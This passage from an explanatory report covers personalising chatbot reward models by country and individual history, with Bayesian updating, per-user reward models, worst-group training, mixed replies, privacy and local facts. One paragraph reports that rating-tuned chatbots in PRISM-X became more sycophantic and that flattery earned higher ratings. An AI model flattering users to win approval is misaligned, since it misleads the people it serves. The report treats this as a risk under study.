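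In the simplest example in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), two equally large groups want opposite answers. Any single policy delivers half of the possible benefit, while a policy that is given each user's group delivers all of it. The paper also shows that a group label unrelated to preferences doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee. Country labels fall between these two cases, usually much closer to the unrelated label, because most disagreement about values is within countries.

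Brodkey and colleagues also developed a training method that protects every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using the same ratio as Gölz and colleagues but calculating it for each group. A ratio of 1 means a group does as well as it would under the best single policy for that group. For the worst-served group, the average ratio was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

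The protection applies to each listed group's average. If a developer lists only country A, the method can satisfy its guarantee while poorly serving the 30% who prefer the secular reply. Listing secular people in country A as a separate group would protect them, but the system would need to know which users belong to that group.

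## Using country as a first guess and then learning about the user

With a fixed country label, the 30% of people in country A who want the secular reply can't change the prediction. A developer could instead use the country as a first guess and revise that guess as each user chooses between answers.

### Revising a 70 percent guess

Suppose a new user in country A sends the message about a loss. Before seeing any of the user's choices, the system estimates a 70% chance that they prefer the faith-based reply (X) to the secular one (Y). It then learns that the user once chose a secular text over a religious one for a wedding reading. If 80% of people who prefer Y would choose the secular text, but only 20% of people who prefer X would, that choice is four times as likely from someone who prefers Y.

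Bayes' rule gives the revised probability. The odds of X are the chance of X divided by the chance of Y, and each such choice divides them by four:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 2.33 \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2.33}{4} = 0.58 \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{0.58}{4} = 0.15$$

As probabilities, these are 70% at first, 37% after one secular choice and 13% after two. One secular choice is therefore enough to change which reply the system serves.

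Some of these changes are mistakes, because 20% of people who prefer X also pick the secular text. The table shows how many people in country A get the reply they prefer if the system always gives the more likely one. The last column uses the worldwide figure of 45% for X as the first guess, instead of the national 70%.

| Choices observed | Majority served, country start | Minority served, country start | Everyone, country start | Everyone, worldwide start |
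|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 86% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The minority gains a lot, at a small loss to the majority. Country matters most before the user has made any choices. After that, it affects the decision only when the user's choices are evenly split, which can't happen after one or three choices.

Real evidence is usually weaker. If each secular choice were only 1.2 times as likely to come from someone who prefers Y as from someone who prefers X, it would take five in a row to bring the 70% below 50%. The calculation also assumes that choices are independent among people with the same preference, so two nearly identical wedding requests should count for less than two independent choices.

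### Reward models with a part for each user

A reward model can apply the same idea to many preferences at once. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes the conventional statistical approach, in which each user $i$ has a list of weights $\beta_i$ for the features of an option:

$$\beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The centre $\mu$ is the typical set of weights, which can depend on characteristics such as country. The spread $\Sigma$ is how much individuals vary around it. This is partial pooling, so the more individuals vary, the more weight the model gives to a user's own choices. Most disagreement about values is within countries, so the country's average should lose influence quickly unless individual choices are very noisy.

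Three methods learn what the relevant features are from people's comparisons.

*PAL* (2024) learns a small set of preference prototypes and represents each user as a mixture of them. If $p_k$ is prototype $k$ and $w_{ik}$ is its weight for user $i$, the user's ideal point is

$$a_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\, p_k$$

where the weights are never negative and add up to one. An answer scores higher the better it matches the ideal point. One user might be 80% one prototype and 20% another, while a compatriot has the reverse mixture.

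Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a latent variable $z$, a set of numbers that the model infers from the user's choices. An encoder reads a few comparisons and produces a probability distribution over $z$, and the reward model then scores answers using $z$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid \text{user's comparisons}) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

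The first term is larger when $z$ explains the user's choices well. The second penalizes moving away from a starting distribution $p(z)$, so weak evidence should leave a user close to it. The method uses no personal information, but a developer could give each country its own starting distribution. A later version, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lets $z$ affect the score more when the signal about the user is strong.

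Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a few reward components that all users share, and a set of weights for each user:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_b w_{ib}\, R_b(x,y)$$

Here $R_b(x,y)$ is the score that component $b$ gives to answer $y$. For a new user, the components stay fixed and the model learns only the weights, which takes far less data than training a whole reward model. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so someone who dislikes religious content needs a separate component from the one that rewards it. Eldagla and colleagues' method allows negative weights. On simulated users with conflicting tastes, it predicted 89% of choices with a single component, while LoRe did no better than guessing.

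### Small gains with real people

In its original tests, LoRe predicted 71% of new PRISM participants' choices from about four examples each, compared with 61% for a model without personal weights. These figures are unreliable because LoRe's published code had the formatting error described above, and its developers indicated to Eldagla and colleagues that the error had affected their results. With 50 comparisons from each new user, LoRe also did better than a model without personal weights on summaries of Reddit posts, by 2.4 or 6.2 points depending on the amount of training data. Eldagla and colleagues did not retest that result.

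They tested how well their method adapts to new people in Community Alignment. The part of the model that all users share correctly predicted 66.6% of choices by 60 people it hadn't trained on. Adding an individual part learned from five comparisons per person lowered this to 65.4%. With 50 comparisons per person it was 66.1%, still no better than the shared part alone. The individual parts also didn't improve predictions for people in the training data, even those with at least 250 comparisons.

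Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found similarly small effects in PRISM. A pooled model ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding many kinds of personal information, including people's ratings in other conversations, improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better pooled model with no personal information improved it by 1.11 points.

People have stable differences, at least in how much they like long answers. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things equal. But PRISM participants had a median of only six conversations each, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations were almost uncorrelated. For most features, a person's weights also varied between conversations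 at least as much as the stable weights varied between people. Someone's preferences when choosing a wedding reading may therefore be a poor guide to what they want when grieving.

In simulations that matched the estimated differences between people, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.044 for length between the two halves, each containing about three conversations. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take about 65 conversations, each with up to four rated answers. This is a rough estimate for one feature and one method, but it is far more than the two choices in the invented example.

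The best test with real users is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned and compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model. The second was tuned on everyone's PRISM choices, and the third also used what it had learned about the individual. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

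| Chatbot | Chosen as best first response |
|---|---|
| Tuned with individual preferences | 31.8% |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from pooled tuning. After full conversations, participants rated the individually tuned chatbot only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, and the two didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. The chatbot that was given a description of the user did worse than the generic one, largely because its answers were shorter.

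*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly found that simply adding a user's past interactions to a reward model's input made its predictions worse. A model has to learn how to use this history, as it does with a country label.

### Demographics on top of a person's own answers

If country is a useful first guess, demographic information should help most when the system knows little about the user. Survey experiments support this.

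In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to predict people's World Values Survey answers. It was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the respondent and 60.3% with demographics alone. Given 50 of the respondent's own answers instead, it did about as well (60.6%), and 200 answers raised accuracy to 63.5%. Adding demographics to the respondent's answers brought only a small, statistically insignificant improvement.

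GPT-4o made poor use of those 200 answers. Always guessing the most common answer worldwide was right 65.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.7% when the researchers instead guessed the most common answer among the respondents, from any country, who had agreed most with the person on other questions. They compared this with the worldwide majority, not the national one, so the result doesn't show that like-minded foreigners predict a person's answers better than compatriots do.

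*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 480 survey respondents from 12 countries. When the model had a profile based on the person's answers to the same questions it had to answer, adding demographics raised accuracy only from 90.5% to 90.8%. When the researchers hid everything the person had said about a topic, such as religion, demographics raised accuracy on that topic from 54.8% to 57.4%. The second result is more relevant to a chatbot, which often has to predict a preference on a topic the user has never mentioned.

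These gains may not carry over to choices between chatbot answers. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that adding demographics and experience with AI to the pooled model lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. None of these tests separated country from the other demographic information, so a developer would still have to compare versions of a reward model with neither country nor history, with each alone, and with both.

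The first guess could also come from a fuller demographic profile, like the ones Zhu and colleagues used, or from a description of the person's values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that descriptions a language model wrote from people's past ratings contained more useful information about the raters than demographics did. But these descriptions require past ratings, so they can't replace country for a new user.

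### Protecting the worst-served group

If a developer can't reliably learn what each person wants, it could at least try to stop any group from being served very badly. Standard training minimises the average penalty over all comparisons, so a large group can outweigh a small one. A worst-group objective instead minimises the penalty of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

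Here $\theta$ is the model's settings and $L_g$ is the average penalty for group $g$. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does this by giving more weight during training to groups that the model currently predicts badly. In a test on national survey results, with countries as the groups, the method was more accurate for the worst-served country than ordinary training.

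As with the method by Brodkey and colleagues, protecting a listed country doesn't protect the groups inside it. Suppose a country-conditioned model gives the faith-based reply a 70% chance in country A. Its average penalty there is 0.61, the lowest possible without knowing more about each user, but the penalty is 0.36 for the majority and 1.20 for the minority.

If the developer lists the minority as a separate group but the model still can't tell who belongs to it, the best it can do is give each reply a 50% chance. Both groups then have a penalty of 0.69, which is an improvement for the minority but makes the average for country A worse. To separate the groups, users could identify themselves, or the model could infer their group from their choices.

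Groups inferred from choices might be more useful than demographic ones. *Value Profiles* sorted raters into clusters that explained their ratings better than the most predictive demographic trait did. But if a person has made only a few choices, the system may put them in the wrong cluster, and the objective would then protect the wrong people.

### Showing several views, or asking

A chatbot that doesn't know what a user wants could offer both faith-based and secular comfort in one reply. Whether this is better than guessing depends on how much people value a mixed reply. Suppose a user's preferred reply is worth 1, the other reply is worth 0, and a mixed reply is worth 0.8 to everyone. For a new user in country A, the faith-based reply is worth 0.70 on average, so the mixed reply is better. After the user makes one secular choice, the best single reply is worth 0.63, so the mixed reply's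 advantage grows. After two secular choices, the secular reply is worth 0.87, and the chatbot should give only that reply.

The same reasoning applies to asking the user, if the answer settles the matter. Asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience is less than 0.30 for the new user, 0.37 after one secular choice, and 0.13 after two. Both options are most useful when the evidence about the user conflicts with the first guess.

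Mixed replies are longer, and a grieving person may not want a survey of worldviews. They also don't work when the user needs a single text, such as the wording of a condolence card.

On average, PRISM participants rated the importance of summarising different views at 76 out of 100 and of reflecting their own values or culture at only 54, the lowest of the seven qualities that Chen and colleagues analysed. But when participants later compared two answers from the same model, they didn't give higher ratings to answers with more phrases signalling different viewpoints. Counting phrases is a crude measure, so this is only weak evidence that people don't reward what they say they want.

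Questions to users should probably be specific. Chen and colleagues found that people's general priorities didn't improve predictions, but their requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how much they rewarded length in later conversations. By analogy, asking whether someone wants religious content in replies about grief may be more useful than asking how important their culture is to them. The system can also choose questions that reduce its remaining uncertainty about the user. Poddar and colleagues select the comparisons most informative about $z$, and *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) adapts its questions to each new user, although its experiments used simulated users.

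The answers may stay useful for years. When *PRISM-X* showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed out of politeness or haste, since 47% also edited the text.

### The costs of learning about a user

*PRISM-X* also asked participants how useful and comfortable they found six ways of personalising a chatbot, and how much control each would give them. Methods that rely on people's explicit preferences or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits. By this measure, people would rather answer a question about their preferences than have a system guess them from their country.

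A history of choices is also more sensitive than a country label. A record suggesting that someone in a devout country avoids religious answers could endanger that person if their family or government saw it. People whose values differ from their country's majority stand to gain the most from personalisation, but they may also be the most harmed by a leak. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the record on the user's device and letting the user inspect and delete it.

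Personalisation can also reinforce a mistake. In the invented example, 13% of people who make two secular choices still prefer the faith-based reply. If the system then shows them only secular replies, they have no way to correct it through their choices. The same can happen to someone whose views change. Occasionally offering both replies would give the system new evidence, but it would also mean sometimes showing people a reply they don't want.

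A related danger is that the chatbot learns to tell people what they want to hear. In *PRISM-X*, the tuned chatbots scored 0.5 points higher than the others on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a participant rating 2.25 points higher, holding length and other traits constant. The tuned group included both pooled and individually tuned chatbots, so the 0.5-point difference shows a risk of training on people's ratings in general. A chatbot that also knew a user's opinions could tailor its flattery more easily.

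### Local facts

Some answers should depend on country regardless of the user's values. The emergency number, for example, is 999 in the United Kingdom and 911 in the United States. Essentially all of the variation is between countries, so there is no minority within either country that needs a different answer. Tax rules, voting ages and the units in a recipe also depend on place, though a user may still prefer different units.

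For factual questions that depend on the country, such as which emergency number to call, the system should look up the answer instead of learning it from preferences. If a user picks an answer with the wrong emergency number, that isn't evidence that they prefer the wrong number.

The relevant country also depends on the question. A Nigerian citizen living in London needs the British emergency number but has to follow Nigerian rules to renew a Nigerian passport. A single "country" field can't serve both purposes.

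Customs are less clear-cut, because how long a family mourns or what guests bring to a funeral may differ by religion or region within a country. As in the earlier example of divorce in Pakistan, a chatbot can describe what is common locally without assuming the user agrees with it.

Preference datasets mix facts and values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which a participant asked who the South African president was. One answer named Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018, and the other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa. The participant preferred the correct answer, as almost anyone in any country would. The question names South Africa, so a reward model doesn't need the user's location to score the answers. It would need the location if the question were only "Who is the president?"

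If a test mixes questions about local facts with questions about values, a developer could mistake better local knowledge for better predictions of people's values. Suppose 5% of test comparisons depend on a local fact, and a global model gets half of them right while a country-conditioned model gets them all right. The country label then raises overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points without predicting anyone's values. Scoring the factual questions separately would reveal this, and the developer could then give the chatbot the user's location for those questions without using it to guess their views on religion or divorce.
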